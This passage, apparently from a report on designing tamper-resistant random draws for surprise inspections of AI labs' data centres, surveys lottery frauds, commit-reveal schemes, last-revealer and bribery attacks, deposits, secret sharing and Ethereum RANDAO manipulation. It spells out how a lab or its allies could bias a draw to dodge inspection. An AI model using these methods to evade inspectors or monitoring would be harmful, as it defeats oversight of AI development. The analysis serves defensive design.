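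December birthdays got an average position of 121.5, against 201 for January and an expected 183.5. The military eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which covered 26 of the 31 days in December but only 14 in January. Fewer than one fair draw in 10,000 would show so strong a trend across the year. Statisticians noticed the trend in the published results, and the New York Times reported their complaint about five weeks after the draw. The result stood, but for the next lottery, statisticians at the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, prepared random orders for loading the capsules.

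On 24 April 1980, a group rigged Pennsylvania's televised daily lottery, which produced 666. Each of three machines blew air through ten numbered balls until one rose up a tube. The presenter, Nick Perry, had arranged for a colleague to inject paint into copies of every ball except the fours and sixes. A lottery official gave the group access to the real balls, and a stagehand swapped them for the copies. The heavier balls stayed down, which left eight possible results out of 1,000. Two of Perry's associates bet on all eight. At odds of 500 to 1, a dollar on each cost $8 and returned $500.

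Viewers saw nothing wrong, but heavy betting on the same eight numbers started rumours. Investigators traced a call to the television station from a bar where the associates had bought tickets. Prosecutors brought charges later that year, and a jury convicted Perry and the lottery official in 1981.

The Hot Lotto fraud lasted much longer. Eddie Tipton, head of information security at the association that ran draws for several US state lotteries, wrote software for its random number generators. On a few dates each year, hidden code replaced the unpredictable seed with one that Tipton could largely work out in advance. That cut the likely results from almost 11 million combinations to a few hundred. An outside laboratory had examined the software and missed the code.

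Tipton bought the winning ticket for a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot in December 2010. The lottery refused to pay because the people claiming the prize wouldn't say who had bought the ticket. In October 2014 investigators released video of the purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. Police arrested him in January 2015. The first rigged win had been in Colorado in 2005, more than nine years earlier. Investigators found the code only after the arrest, on a machine from an earlier draw in Wisconsin.

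Only the draft lottery's flaw showed up in the drawn numbers, and nobody seems to have cheated there. The two frauds came to light because people tried to profit from them by placing bets and claiming a prize. An AI lab that used early knowledge of an inspection to tidy up a site would attract less attention. The Hot Lotto case also weakens Eastlake's argument for taking seeds from lotteries, because even insiders who rig a lottery only for the prize money may be able to sell early knowledge of the result.

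### Physical and cryptographic draws compared

| | Dice or balls pick entries directly | Dice make a seed for a public rule | Cryptography makes the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can understand it? | Almost anyone | Almost anyone can follow the roll, and a calculator or program does the rest | Many people can follow the steps, but few can judge why they are secure |
| Who must be present? | Witnesses, for the whole draw | Witnesses, for a few minutes | Nobody |
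| What can a remote sceptic check? | A video, which can't show whether a die is loaded | That the seed gives the published sample, but not that the roll was fair | Every calculation, but not whether the contributors conspired |
| How many insiders must collude? | Perhaps one with skilful hands, though the Pennsylvania fraud took at least four | Perhaps one, but only with control of enough digits | From one to all of the contributors, depending on the design |

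People disagree most about the first row. Cordero says that officials chose simpler methods over technically better ones, and that some avoided even dice because of their association with gambling. Calandrino and colleagues reply that most voters don't understand the statistics behind an audit either, but accept audits because independent experts understand them. That seems right, but it requires people to trust the experts. Bonneau, who favours cryptographic beacons, still calls public trust "the primary challenge".

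Even a draw that everyone understands may not win trust. After the Texas roll, Radcliffe reports, the activist Joe Oltmann objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count. He was objecting to sampling, so changing how the seed was made could not have resolved his complaint.

The second and third rows may matter more for AI inspections. A foreign government or a rival lab has little reason to trust a draw held in a room it can't enter, and an inspector who wants surprise visits every week can't keep assembling witnesses for the draws.

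### Gray's gatherings

Another answer to distrust is to let the doubters make the seed themselves. Gray, in *Large Scale Secure Sortition Part 1*, proposes this for choosing legislators by lot, where a suspicion of rigging could have violent consequences. (Citizens' assemblies, which have less power, often settle for numbered balls.)

The inspector's 28 possible pairs of data centres can be numbered 0 to 27. A lab, the inspector and a journalist each write down a number in that range, and they all reveal their numbers together. If they wrote 19, 8 and 23, the total is 50. Dividing by 28 leaves a remainder of 22, so the inspector visits pair 22. Whatever the others write, each of the journalist's 28 choices leads to a different pair. If the journalist chooses at random and nobody sees that number before the reveal, the result is random even if the other two conspire.

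Gray scales this up to 2 million candidates for one seat. They meet in the morning in 2,000 groups of 1,000, and each group uses the same arithmetic to choose one person. In the evening those 2,000 people meet and choose one of themselves. Each person's chance is 1/1,000 × 1/2,000, or one in 2 million. If the groups differ in size, the evening draw gives more tickets to people from larger ones. Even if everyone in one morning group conspired, their favourite would still have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance in the evening.

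Contributors must reveal their numbers simultaneously. Gray's favourite method is to write the numbers on flame-proof cards and burn the envelopes that contain the cards. This also stops contributors from refusing to open their envelopes.

Gray admits that the gatherings would be expensive and that an envelope somebody can see through would weaken the scheme. One reader noted that people are bad at inventing random numbers, and Gray suggested that they roll dice or flip coins. Another pointed out that a single card added after the reveal would break the system, and Gray proposed filming the reveal and checking the sum on a pocket calculator. Keith Sutherland doubted that people would turn up, and hadn't heard anyone who buys lottery tickets complain of rigged draws. The Pennsylvania and Hot Lotto cases show that draws can be rigged, but Sutherland's point about attendance is harder to answer.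 An AI inspector could avoid the attendance problem by inviting a few dozen people who distrust one another.

### Mixing several sources

Educated Guesswork suggests using dice, a lottery and sealed numbers together, joining the results in an order fixed beforehand and feeding them into the generator. Only one of the sources then needs to be random, provided that nobody can adjust the others after learning its value.

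The rule should hash the joined values rather than add them. Suppose the journalist sees the 19 and the 8 before writing anything. To send the inspector to pair 3, the journalist writes 4, because 19 + 8 + 4 is 31, which leaves a remainder of 3. Bonneau calls addition a poor choice because the last contributor can pick any outcome. With a hash, the journalist has to grind, trying different values until one gives pair 3.

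Hashing alone doesn't solve the problem. If the journalist may submit a long number, it takes 28 tries on average to hit pair 3, which a laptop can do in far less than a second. The journalist would then decide the result even if the dice and the lottery were both fair. Hashing helps much more when the last source has few possible values.

Being able to choose among even ten seeds can be enough to hide a fraud. In a roll like Colorado's, everyone knows the first 19 digits before the last person rolls. Suppose that person can make the die land on any face and has an accomplice with a laptop to work out which sample each face would produce. If a fair sample would expose the fraud 60 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten possible seeds misses it is over 99 percent. Rolling all the dice at once would remove the advantage of rolling last.

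A value can be exploited as soon as somebody learns it, which may be long before it is published. If a lottery insider tells a contributor the winning numbers in advance, that contributor can search for a number that gives a seed they want before the lottery takes place, and so in effect moves last. Contributors are safer sealing their numbers before the lottery and opening them afterwards, because an insider who knows the winning numbers still can't compute the seed without knowing every sealed number. Another remedy is a delay function, which takes a known minimum time to compute even on the fastest hardware, so the last contributor can't finish testing a value before the deadline. Sealing is simpler, but unless the organiser holds the envelopes, a contributor who dislikes the lottery result can refuse to open theirs.

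## Making the seed by commit-reveal

In a commit-reveal draw, each contributor publishes a commitment to a secret number. Once all the commitments are in, the contributors open them and combine the numbers into a seed. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment stops contributors from changing their numbers after seeing the others, but it works even if they never meet.

Suppose a regulator's inspector will visit one of 20 data centres, numbered 0 to 19, and site 4 belongs to a lab. The lab, the inspector and a civil-society group choose the site in four steps.

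1. The organiser publishes the site list, the selection rule, a deadline for committing and a deadline for opening.
2. Each contributor picks a number from 0 to 19 at random. The lab picks 7, the inspector 12 and the group 5. Each then joins the name of the draw, its own name, its number and a long random salt (to prevent guessing), and publishes the hash of the result.
3. After the first deadline, each contributor publishes its number and salt. Everyone recomputes the three hashes to check that nobody has switched numbers.
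4. The numbers add up to 24. Dividing by 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the inspector visits site 4.

### Why one honest contributor is enough

Gray's gatherings relied on the fact that one random number makes the total random, even if everyone else conspires. To prove it for this draw, let *x* be the group's random number and *c* the sum of the other two. Exactly one of the 20 equally likely values of *x* leads to any given site *j*, so

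P(site *j*) = P(*x* = *j* − *c*, modulo 20) = 1/20,

whatever *c* is.

The proof requires that the group's number is random, that the other numbers don't depend on it, and that everyone opens their commitments. *SoK*, a survey of public randomness by Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic, says that one honest contribution makes a commit-reveal seed unpredictable, but the seed can still be biased because the last contributor can decide whether to open their commitment.

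The lab can make its number depend on the group's without knowing the group's number. Many schemes combine numbers by XOR instead of addition. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 0111 and 0101 give 0010. The same proof applies, but two equal numbers cancel out. The lab could wait for the group's commitment, publish the same hash as its own, and later repeat the group's opening. The seed would then depend only on the inspector's number. Including each contributor's name in the hashed text prevents this, because the text behind the copied hash would contain the group's name instead of the lab's.

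### The last-revealer attack

Suppose the inspector and the group have opened their 12 and 5, but the lab hasn't yet opened its 7. The lab can work out that opening it would send the inspector to the lab's own site. If the rule drops missing numbers, the lab can stay silent, which makes the total 17 and sends the inspector to site 17. This is called the last-revealer attack, and it lets the lab choose between only two seeds.

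If the rule adds the numbers together, the lab can always escape with two seeds to choose from, because opening its number moves the result by seven places and the two seeds can't both select site 4. XOR has the same weakness. If the rule instead hashes the numbers together, the two seeds behave like separate draws, and both select site 4 one time in 400.

However, hashing requires longer numbers. If the group can submit only 20 different numbers, at most 20 seeds are possible once the others have chosen theirs, and there is a 36 percent chance that none of those seeds selects a given site. Each contributor should therefore submit about 256 random bits. With numbers that long, XOR is no worse than hashing against this attack if the selection rule hashes the seed before using it, as the IETF's does.

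If *k* colluders reveal last, each can reveal or stay silent, so together they can choose among 2<sup>*k*</sup> seeds. If they use this choice to protect a lab whose normal chance of inspection is *s*, the lab is inspected only if all of those seeds select it, which has probability *s*<sup>2<sup>*k*</sup></sup>. They can also get a rival inspected if at least one of the seeds selects it.

| Colluders revealing last | Seeds to choose from | Chance of inspection, normally 5% | Chance of inspection, normally 25% | Chance of hitting a rival, normally 5% |
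|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25% | 6.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0006% | 0.39% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 8 | Below 0.0000001% | 0.0015% | 33.7% |

These figures assume that the colluders see everyone else's numbers before deciding, that withholding a number carries no penalty, and that each combination of numbers acts as a fresh draw. They also assume that the colluders care only about whether the inspector visits this one site. Under these assumptions, colluders can avoid an inspection much more easily than they can force one.

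### Would anyone notice?

Everyone can see that a number is missing, but Choi (2025) points out in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings* that a participant deliberately withholding its number looks the same as an honest one going offline. A lab with a 5 percent chance of inspection would need to withhold its number in fewer than one draw in 20. With weekly draws, that would be two or three times a year.

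Statistical tests on the published seeds would not help much either. Choi gives the example of an attacker who makes every bit of a seed match the first, so the seed is all zeros or all ones. Each bit on its own is still equally likely to be zero or one. An attacker could also steer seeds according to a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can detect.

An inspector could learn more by requiring labs to publish their numbers even after missing the deadline. A lab whose connection really failed can publish its number the next day, and anyone can then calculate which site the draw would have selected with that number. After an honest failure, that would be the lab's own site about one time in 20. The chance of this happening after both of two honest failures would be about 1 in 400. A lab could claim to have lost its number, so the rules would also need a penalty for that.

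### Four ways to handle a missing number

| Rule | What silence can achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the number | *k* colluders choose among 2<sup>*k*</sup> seeds | The attack is free |
| Restart without the silent contributor | *k* colluders get up to *k* + 1 draws, one after another | Delay, and an honest contributor may lose its place |
| Restart and take a deposit | The same extra draws, at a price | Honest failures cost money, and some contributors can't afford to take part |
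| Recover the number from shares that others hold | Nothing, unless too many share holders refuse to help | Enough share holders can read the numbers early |

Tor, a network that hides who visits which website, leaves out numbers that are never opened. Goulet and Kadianakis (2015), in *Random Number Generation During Tor Voting*, designed a daily draw among the servers that keep Tor's official directory. The servers commit between midnight and noon and open between noon and midnight. The opened numbers are then hashed together with the servers' identities and the previous day's value. An earlier Tor Project draft described a plain commit-reveal scheme only as a starting point: "I don't think we should actually build it." But the alternatives needed more advanced cryptography. Tor Project's *Security Analysis* acknowledges that *b* dishonest servers can choose among 2<sup>*b*</sup> outcomes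 and accepts this as good enough for now.

Two of Tor's other problems would matter more for inspections. Most servers reveal their numbers soon after noon, so a server that waits to reveal its own can know the result about 12 hours early. That is acceptable for Tor, but a lab could use those hours to prepare its site. A server could also reveal its number to only half the others just before the deadline, leaving the two halves with different seeds. An inspector should therefore use a short reveal period and a single public noticeboard.

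Dropping unopened numbers is safer if another source of randomness arrives after the opening deadline. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) makes opening optional and mixes in the hash of a later block from a blockchain. The last contributor can still stay silent, but doesn't know whether doing so will produce a better seed. A public lottery held after the deadline would have the same effect. However, an insider who knows the lottery numbers in advance or can influence the block can again compare the two possible seeds.

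If a contributor stays silent, everybody can start again with new numbers instead of dropping the missing one. But if the silent contributor can rejoin, it can keep forcing restarts until it gets a favourable result, which *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) calls selective abort. Excluding anyone who stays silent limits *k* colluders to *k* + 1 draws. With two colluders, a 5 percent chance of inspection then falls to 0.0125 percent, which is still 20 times the chance when missing numbers are dropped. However, colluders could get honest contributors excluded by knocking them offline.

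### How large a deposit?

Under the third rule, each contributor pays a deposit *d* before committing and forfeits it by staying silent. Suppose a contributor gains *U* from a good result, and a fresh draw gives that result with probability *p*. The contributor has just seen that opening will produce a bad result. Opening gains nothing and returns the deposit. Staying silent costs *d* and brings an expected gain of *pU* from the new draw, so it pays if

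*d* < *pU*.

In a lottery with a $100 million prize and a one in a million chance of winning, a $100 deposit is enough, because a cheat who forces a new draw will almost certainly lose that one too. If a lab faces a $100 million sanction when the inspector visits, and the inspection rate is 5 percent, a new draw lets it avoid the visit 95 percent of the time, so the deposit has to be $95 million. The threshold stays the same if the lab can force several new draws, because it faces the same choice each time it is selected. If only half of all visits would lead to the sanction, the deposit could be half as large.

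Bonneau concludes instead that *d* must exceed *U*(1 − *p*)/*p*, because a cheat who keeps forcing new draws until the result is good needs 1/*p* − 1 of them on average. For the lottery, that would mean a deposit of about $100 trillion, although the same slide suggests that deposits might work for low-probability events. The fraction seems to be inverted. The expected cost of cheating is *d*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which exceeds *U* when *d* > *Up*/(1 − *p*), or $1.9 billion for the lab.

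An honest contributor already gets the good result with probability *p*, which that corrected version ignores, so cheating adds only (1 − *p*)*U*. Requiring *d*(1 − *p*)/*p* to exceed (1 − *p*)*U* gives *d* > *pU* again, or more than $95 million.

Few civil-society groups could pay that. A smaller deposit for the group would not be safe, even if the group doesn't care which site the inspector visits, because the lab could pay the group to stay silent. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes a contract that would automate such a sale on Ethereum, a blockchain whose own random draw has a similar weakness. Bidders offer money for publishing or withholding, and the contract pays the seller once the seller proves which one it did.

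Choi adds that deposits punish honest failures along with dishonest ones, which gives attackers another reason to knock a rival offline. The organiser also has to know how much a result is worth to a cheat. This is hard to estimate for a single inspection, where the damage to a lab's reputation may exceed any fine, and harder for a seed that many agencies use.

If a lab doesn't reveal its own number, the inspector could impose a milder penalty by visiting that lab. The lab then could not avoid a visit by withholding its number, and an honest lab with a broken connection would face only an inspection. But the lab could still bribe the group.

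### Recovering the number

The fourth rule removes the benefit of staying silent by letting the others reconstruct a missing number. Adi Shamir's method of secret sharing makes this possible. Suppose the group's secret is 5. The group draws a straight line that has height 5 at position 0 and rises by 3 at each step, then gives out the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share is not enough because a line from any starting height can pass through that point. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share gives no information about the secret. They also use curves instead of straight lines when more than two shares should be required.

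Each contributor encrypts one share of its secret number for each of the others and publishes the encrypted shares with its commitment. In a *publicly verifiable* scheme, it also publishes a proof that the shares are consistent, so anyone can reject bad ones before the opening begins. If a contributor then doesn't open its commitment, the others publish their shares of its number and recover it, so the seed is the same as if the contributor had opened.

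This protection removes the guarantee that one honest contributor is enough. Suppose there are ten contributors and any six can recover a secret. Six colluders could then read the honest contributors' numbers before choosing their own, and so steer the seed. Five could block recovery by refusing to publish their shares. Requiring nine shares would make early reading harder, but two colluders could then block recovery. With only a lab, an inspector and a civil-society group, any two must be able to recover the third's number, so the lab and the inspector could read the group's. Recovery therefore works best with a larger set of contributors, most of whom have no reason to conspire.

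Choi describes a scheme called Economically Viable Randomness that pays colluders to betray one another. Each contributor pays a deposit and holds a share of the secret seed, and recovering the seed takes the shares of just over two-thirds of them. If some contributors pool their shares early, any one of them can report it and collect a reward, while all the others lose their deposits. The design assumes the profit from cheating is at most a third of the total deposits, so if cheating could avoid a $100 million sanction, the deposits would have to total about $300 million.

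### Cleve's limit

Better cryptographic messages alone can't remove the last revealer's advantage. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved this for two parties who exchange messages to agree on a random bit. If honest parties always agree and the exchange takes *r* rounds, at least one party can push the other's result away from 50 percent by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With ten rounds, that is at least 1.2 percentage points. The cheater needs no special computing power and only has to follow the rules until the right moment to quit.

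In the proof, each party needs a backup answer in case the other quits. Before the first message, the two backups are independent, so if both are fair they match only half the time, but by the end they always match. The match must therefore improve at some point, which means that one party's current answer carries information that the other's previous backup lacks. A party that sees an answer it likes can continue for one more round, or otherwise quit at once and leave the other with the older backup. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 versions of this strategy and shows that their average bias reaches the limit, so at least one version's bias must reach it too.

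More rounds reduce the damage a cheat can do by quitting. Cleve describes a scheme that takes the majority of many coin tosses, so a cheat who quits after seeing a toss can affect only that toss. With 101 tosses, a single toss decides the majority about 8 percent of the time.

Cleve extends the result to larger groups by treating them as two camps. Beimel, Omri and Orlov, in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, state that when at least half the parties can be malicious, the malicious parties can cause a bias of order 1/*r*. Secret sharing is consistent with this limit because it relies on an honest majority. Deposits are also consistent with it because they make quitting expensive but still possible. Delay functions avoid the limit by letting the other parties recover a missing number through a long computation, without help from share holders.

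### Shuffling the order of opening

An organiser can reduce the last revealer's advantage by choosing who opens last. If the lab has to open first, it can't see the other numbers before deciding whether to open. But somebody still has to open last, and an inspector in that position can favour one site over another.

*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomizes the order in which contributors reveal their secret numbers. Each contributor hashes its number, hashes the result again, and publishes only the second hash. Once everyone has done so, they publish their first hashes, and the rule combines these into a random value that sets the order. Nobody can choose a number that guarantees last place, because the order also depends on the others' first hashes, which are still unpublished when the number is chosen.

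If one of ten contributors works for the lab, that ally goes last, and so gets the final choice, in only one draw in ten. The lab's chance of being inspected is then about 4.5 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if its ally could always go last. With only three contributors, the ally goes last a third of the time, and the lab's chance of being inspected is 3.4 percent.

The method is cheap. Lee and Gee estimate that a draw with three contributors costs about $4.46 in fees on Ethereum when a leader collects most of the messages privately. But the leader sees all the numbers before publishing them, and so can withhold the result, as a last revealer can.

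Contributors can also stay silent during the first round of openings. The last one to publish its first hash can work out the order in advance and refuse to continue if it doesn't like its place. If the organiser then restarts the draw, the contributor gets another chance to publish last. Lee and Gee require deposits to discourage this, but leave the security proofs and the economic analysis to future work. A lab can also see from the published order whom to bribe, and has until that person's turn to agree on a price.

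## How Ethereum's random draw is manipulated for profit

Ethereum holds a random draw every 6.4 minutes to decide who may add blocks of transactions to its blockchain. Each block earns its publisher money, so participants have a motive to cheat, and outsiders can check the public record for signs of it. This makes Ethereum's the best-studied commit-reveal draw with large sums at stake.

Each entrant in the draw, called a validator, deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) puts the total deposits, or stake, at roughly $80 billion. One company or pool can run thousands of validators, and its chance of winning is proportional to its share of the stake.

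Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and epochs of 32 slots. Each slot has one proposer, the validator who may publish a block in it. A seed called RANDAO selects the proposers. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, the technical part of a reference book on Ethereum, randomness also determines who sits on the committees that vote on blocks.

### Publish or skip

Every block changes the RANDAO value. The proposer signs the current epoch number with a private key, and the software hashes the signature and XORs the hash with the old value. Only one signature is valid for each key and epoch, so, as with a VRF, the public key works as a commitment and the proposer can't grind through signatures for a favorable result.

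An earlier design used a chain of hashes, much like the one in Eastlake's draft for replacing committee members. An older edition of eth2book calls it clunky, partly because a proposer whose block was dropped from the blockchain had already revealed the secret.

A proposer's only choice is whether to publish a block. Skipping it forfeits the reward and leaves the RANDAO value unchanged. The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next.

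Skipping is useful only at the end of an epoch, because if somebody else publishes a later block, their signature changes the value in a way the skipper can't predict. But a staker that owns the last *k* slots can choose among 2<sup>*k*</sup> seeds, like any group of last revealers.

Suppose a staker with 20 percent of the stake owns slots 31 and 32. After slot 30 it can calculate all four possible seeds and see how many slots each would give it. A seed would give it 6.4 slots on average.

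| Choice | Slots won | Blocks given up | Slots won at the very end | Value of those end slots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Skip slot 31 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Skip slot 32 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.66 | 8.66 |
| Skip both | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 6.90 |

The slots won are hypothetical, but the values of the end slots come from Alpturer and Weinberg (2024). These values measure, in blocks, how much a 20 percent staker gains from being able to manipulate the next draw too. A staker that ignored future draws would skip slot 31, for a net gain of eight blocks. Skipping slot 32 gains only seven but is better in the long run.

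### How much skipping is worth

Alpturer and Weinberg found the best strategy by repeated correction, because a staker that owned a whole epoch would have over four billion seeds to choose from, too many to list every situation. They gave a value to each possible number of end slots, worked out the best choices under those values, and used the results to correct the values. The strategy stopped changing after fewer than ten rounds.

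A staker with 20 percent of the stake can publish 20.68 percent of the blocks by manipulating the draw. That is about 17,800 extra blocks a year, or 3.4 percent more than its fair share. The gain is small because the staker has the last slot in only one epoch in five, and it loses a block each time it skips a slot.

Reynouard (2026), in *Pseudo-MDPs*, reached similar results with a faster and more general method. The method applies whenever someone chooses among options supplied by chance, as when a taxi driver picks from the rides on offer. Planning ahead added very little to the short-sighted strategy of maximising the next epoch's blocks. Reynouard expects a rational attacker to prefer the short-sighted strategy because it is simpler and less prone to bugs, and calls the attack's performance "unimpressive".

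### Removing someone else's block

A large staker can also remove an honest proposer's block from the chain, along with that proposer's signature. This tactic is called forking, and *Forking the RANDAO*, by Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, added it to the model.

Suppose the 20 percent staker owns slot 31 and the first slot of the next epoch, while an honest validator owns slot 32. The staker builds its block for slot 31 in secret. The honest validator sees an empty slot 31 and builds on the block from slot 30. The staker then publishes its hidden block with a new one on top.

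Validators vote in every slot, and the branch with more votes wins. The staker's branch gets the staker's own 20 percent of the votes in each of two slots, plus a temporary bonus worth 40 percent of a slot's votes, which Ethereum gives to a new block published on time. The total of 80 percent just matches the 80 percent of voters who backed the honest block. The staker has to hide its first block before it sees the honest validator's signature, but if that signature produces a better seed, the staker can abandon the hidden block and lose only that block.

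| Share of stake | Blocks with skipping | Blocks with skipping and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

Forking matters mainly for large stakers. A staker with 30 percent of the stake manipulates 38 percent of epochs under the most profitable strategy. To publish half of all blocks, a staker that both forks and skips needs 42 percent of the stake, compared with 46 percent if it only skips.

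### When some blocks are worth more

These calculations treat all blocks as equally valuable, but in practice proposers also earn maximal extractable value (MEV) by choosing and ordering the transactions in a block. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg therefore tested other reward patterns, without forking.

In one, 40 percent of a skipped block's reward rolls over to the next block, so a staker that skips slot 31 and publishes in slot 32 recovers some of its loss. This raises the income of a staker with 20 percent of the stake only from 20.68 to 20.70 percent of the total.

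Rewards have a larger effect on the gain from manipulation when consecutive blocks are worth more together than separately. Someone who controls several blocks in a row can, for example, wait for prices on two exchanges to drift apart before trading between them. If *k* consecutive blocks earn *k*√*k* instead of *k*, a staker with 15 percent of the stake gains 3.2 percent over honest play, up from 2.7 percent. If five or more in a row earn a bonus worth ten blocks, a staker with 30 percent gains over 10 percent, up from 4.8 percent.

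Alpturer and colleagues describe these patterns as illustrations rather than estimates. Ethereum's records show that the block after a missed slot earns about twice the usual protocol reward, but they show little systematic profit from consecutive blocks so far.

An attacker may also want one particular slot. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (*Slot a la carte*, 2025) warn that stakers could collude temporarily to capture a lucrative slot through a series of manipulations. Their online summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, reports simulations in which this approach significantly lowered the stake an attacker needs to be a serious threat. A lab trying to avoid one inspection has a similar aim, so average gains over a year may understate what the lab could achieve.

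### What happens on the live chain

There is little sign that anyone does this. Alpturer and Weinberg counted missed slots over about 125,000 epochs. Validators missed 0.95 percent of slots on average. They missed more in the first three slots of each epoch, when proposers have had less time to react, but not noticeably more at the end.

Nagy and colleagues examined blocks from September 2022 to October 2024. Lido, the largest staking pool, owned at least the last slot in 47,694 epochs and missed one or more of its end slots in only 80 of them. The resulting seeds gave it 746 slots, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. In 12,883 other cases, Lido published all its blocks even though skipping would have won it more slots.

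They also found two occasions when Lido's validators displaced someone else's block near the end of an epoch and won eight slots instead of seven. This is weak evidence of manipulation, since network delays can also cause forks.

Lido may refrain partly for practical reasons. Many separate operators run its validators, and they would have to coordinate within seconds to manipulate the draw. A scandal could also drive away customers and reduce the value of the ether they hold.

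However, these tests could easily miss occasional cheating. Over 80 epochs, chance alone typically moves the total by about 23 slots in either direction, so ten deliberate skips that each won two extra slots would probably not stand out. The test also counts all slots equally, regardless of what each was worth.

After a skip, outsiders can't calculate the seed the proposer rejected, because only the proposer knows the missing signature. Forking leaves better evidence because the honest proposer has already published a signature, so anyone can compare the seeds with and without it.

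### Selling the choice

Proposers could also sell the choice of whether to skip a block, using the bribery contract from *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* The contract holds the buyer's money, so neither side has to trust the other. Its fees came to less than $10 at July 2025 prices. Ethereum does not confiscate proposers' deposits for skipping a block.

Such a market could turn separate validators into a cartel without any prior agreement. Twenty stakers with 1 percent each, skipping independently, would gain about 0.02 percentage points in total. A single staker with 20 percent would gain 0.68 points, over 30 times as much. A market would probably capture only part of that difference, because its bidders would want different seeds.

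Rewards for reporting bribes might disrupt the market, and higher pay for honest validators would make bribery more expensive. A seed that proposers can't bias would be a more direct remedy, because they would have no influence over the draw to sell.

### Longer epochs and penalties

Alpturer and Weinberg found that longer epochs reduce the gain from manipulation when all blocks are worth the same, and Alpturer and colleagues found the same for every pattern of reward they tested. If an epoch has twice as many slots, the number of slots a staker wins varies only about 1.4 times as much, so choosing the best seed brings a smaller proportional gain. Making more selections from each seed would not help an inspector, because a lab that wants to avoid one visit doesn't care how many other selections the seed makes.

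Another remedy is to fine proposers for missing late slots. Alpturer and colleagues tested a fine that covers the last eight slots of an epoch, rises towards the end and increases further for multiple misses. Missing only the last slot costs 1.125 times a base amount, and missing the last two costs 2.344 times that amount.

Honest validators who run their own machines accidentally miss roughly 1 to 2 percent of their slots. The average fine for an isolated miss at a random point in the epoch would be about 0.16 times the base amount, a seventh of the fine for skipping the last slot.

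If the base amount is large enough, honesty is the best strategy to within a small tolerance. It is not always the best because a skip occasionally wins enough slots to be worth the fine. Larger stakers and more lucrative rewards require higher fines, and Alpturer and colleagues calculated the minimum only for stakes between 5 and 10 percent, well below Lido's share.

The result also assumes that all other validators are honest and that nobody forks the chain. If someone does, a fine for empty slots might punish the validator whose block the fork removed. The result further assumes that the staker earns income only from blocks, so a large enough bribe could still make skipping worthwhile.

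Some people in the Ethereum community favour "social slashing", in which users agree to take away a manipulator's deposit. Nagy and colleagues doubt that a decentralised community could agree on this and enforce it.

### Using RANDAO to choose inspections

An inspector could name a future epoch and use its final RANDAO value as the seed. But *Native Randomness Sourcing with Looser Guarantees*, a forum post about a game that uses RANDAO to give its creatures their traits, points out that anyone who uses the value for another purpose has to work out how much it would cost to bias it.

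A lab could manipulate the draw very cheaply. Ethereum discloses the proposers at least 6.4 minutes ahead, so the lab would have time to find the last proposer and pay them to skip their block whenever it would produce a seed the lab didn't want. The proposer would lose only the reward for that block, usually worth hundreds of dollars.

Ethereum's validators also have a reason to police one another, because they all want more blocks and one staker's extra blocks leave fewer for the others. But when a lab escapes an inspection, the other contributors to the seed may lose nothing.

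Cheating would also be harder to detect in a weekly inspection draw, which produces only 52 results a year, compared with about 82,000 epochs on Ethereum. A lab with a 5 percent chance of inspection each week would go a whole year without a visit 7 percent of the time by luck alone.

Ethereum's designers can estimate what an extra block is worth and set a fine to match, but an inspector can't do the same for an avoided visit. A seed that nobody can change by staying silent would be safer.

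## Taking the seed from a beacon run by one body or a committee

An inspector who takes the seed from a randomness beacon doesn't have to recruit contributors or collect deposits. The beacon publishes values on a schedule, and the inspector only has to name one in advance. The people who might cheat are now the beacon's operators instead of the contributors.

### Naming a future output

In NIST's recipe, the inspector publishes a statement, waits, and then hashes the statement together with the beacon's output. This works only if the statement identifies that output exactly. "Friday at noon" is ambiguous if the beacon publishes every three seconds and two clocks disagree by one second. The committee-run beacon drand numbers its outputs, which it calls rounds, and drand's *Concepts* gives a formula for finding the round at any future time. For example, if a beacon publishes every three seconds,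 the moment 1,000 seconds after its start falls in round 334.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol built around this procedure. It lets an organisation show auditors a random sample of private data, such as the questions in an unpublished AI benchmark. The organisation signs a list with a salted hash of every item and sends it to several independent servers. The draw uses the drand output two rounds after the current one, which leaves the organisation two to five seconds to reach every server. Each server must reject a list that arrives too late, and otherwise signs a receipt with the time. The auditor demands receipts from all the servers, so one honest server is enough to stop the organisation from backdating a list.

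In one test, each server instead picked the next round by its own clock. When arrival times were spread over one second, the servers picked different rounds in a third of trials.

An organisation could still run several draws and show only the one it likes best. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 items are bad and each sample contains 100. One draw misses all ten bad items 35 percent of the time, but at least one of five draws misses them all 88 percent of the time. NoCherry therefore gives each audit a name beforehand. Honest servers accept only one list under that name, and the auditor asks them directly which list they hold. If the organisation has abandoned that list, the audit fails. A genuine breakdown at one server can also fail the audit, because otherwise the organisation could blame a breakdown for a draw it chose to abandon.

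### One operator: NIST and Random UChile

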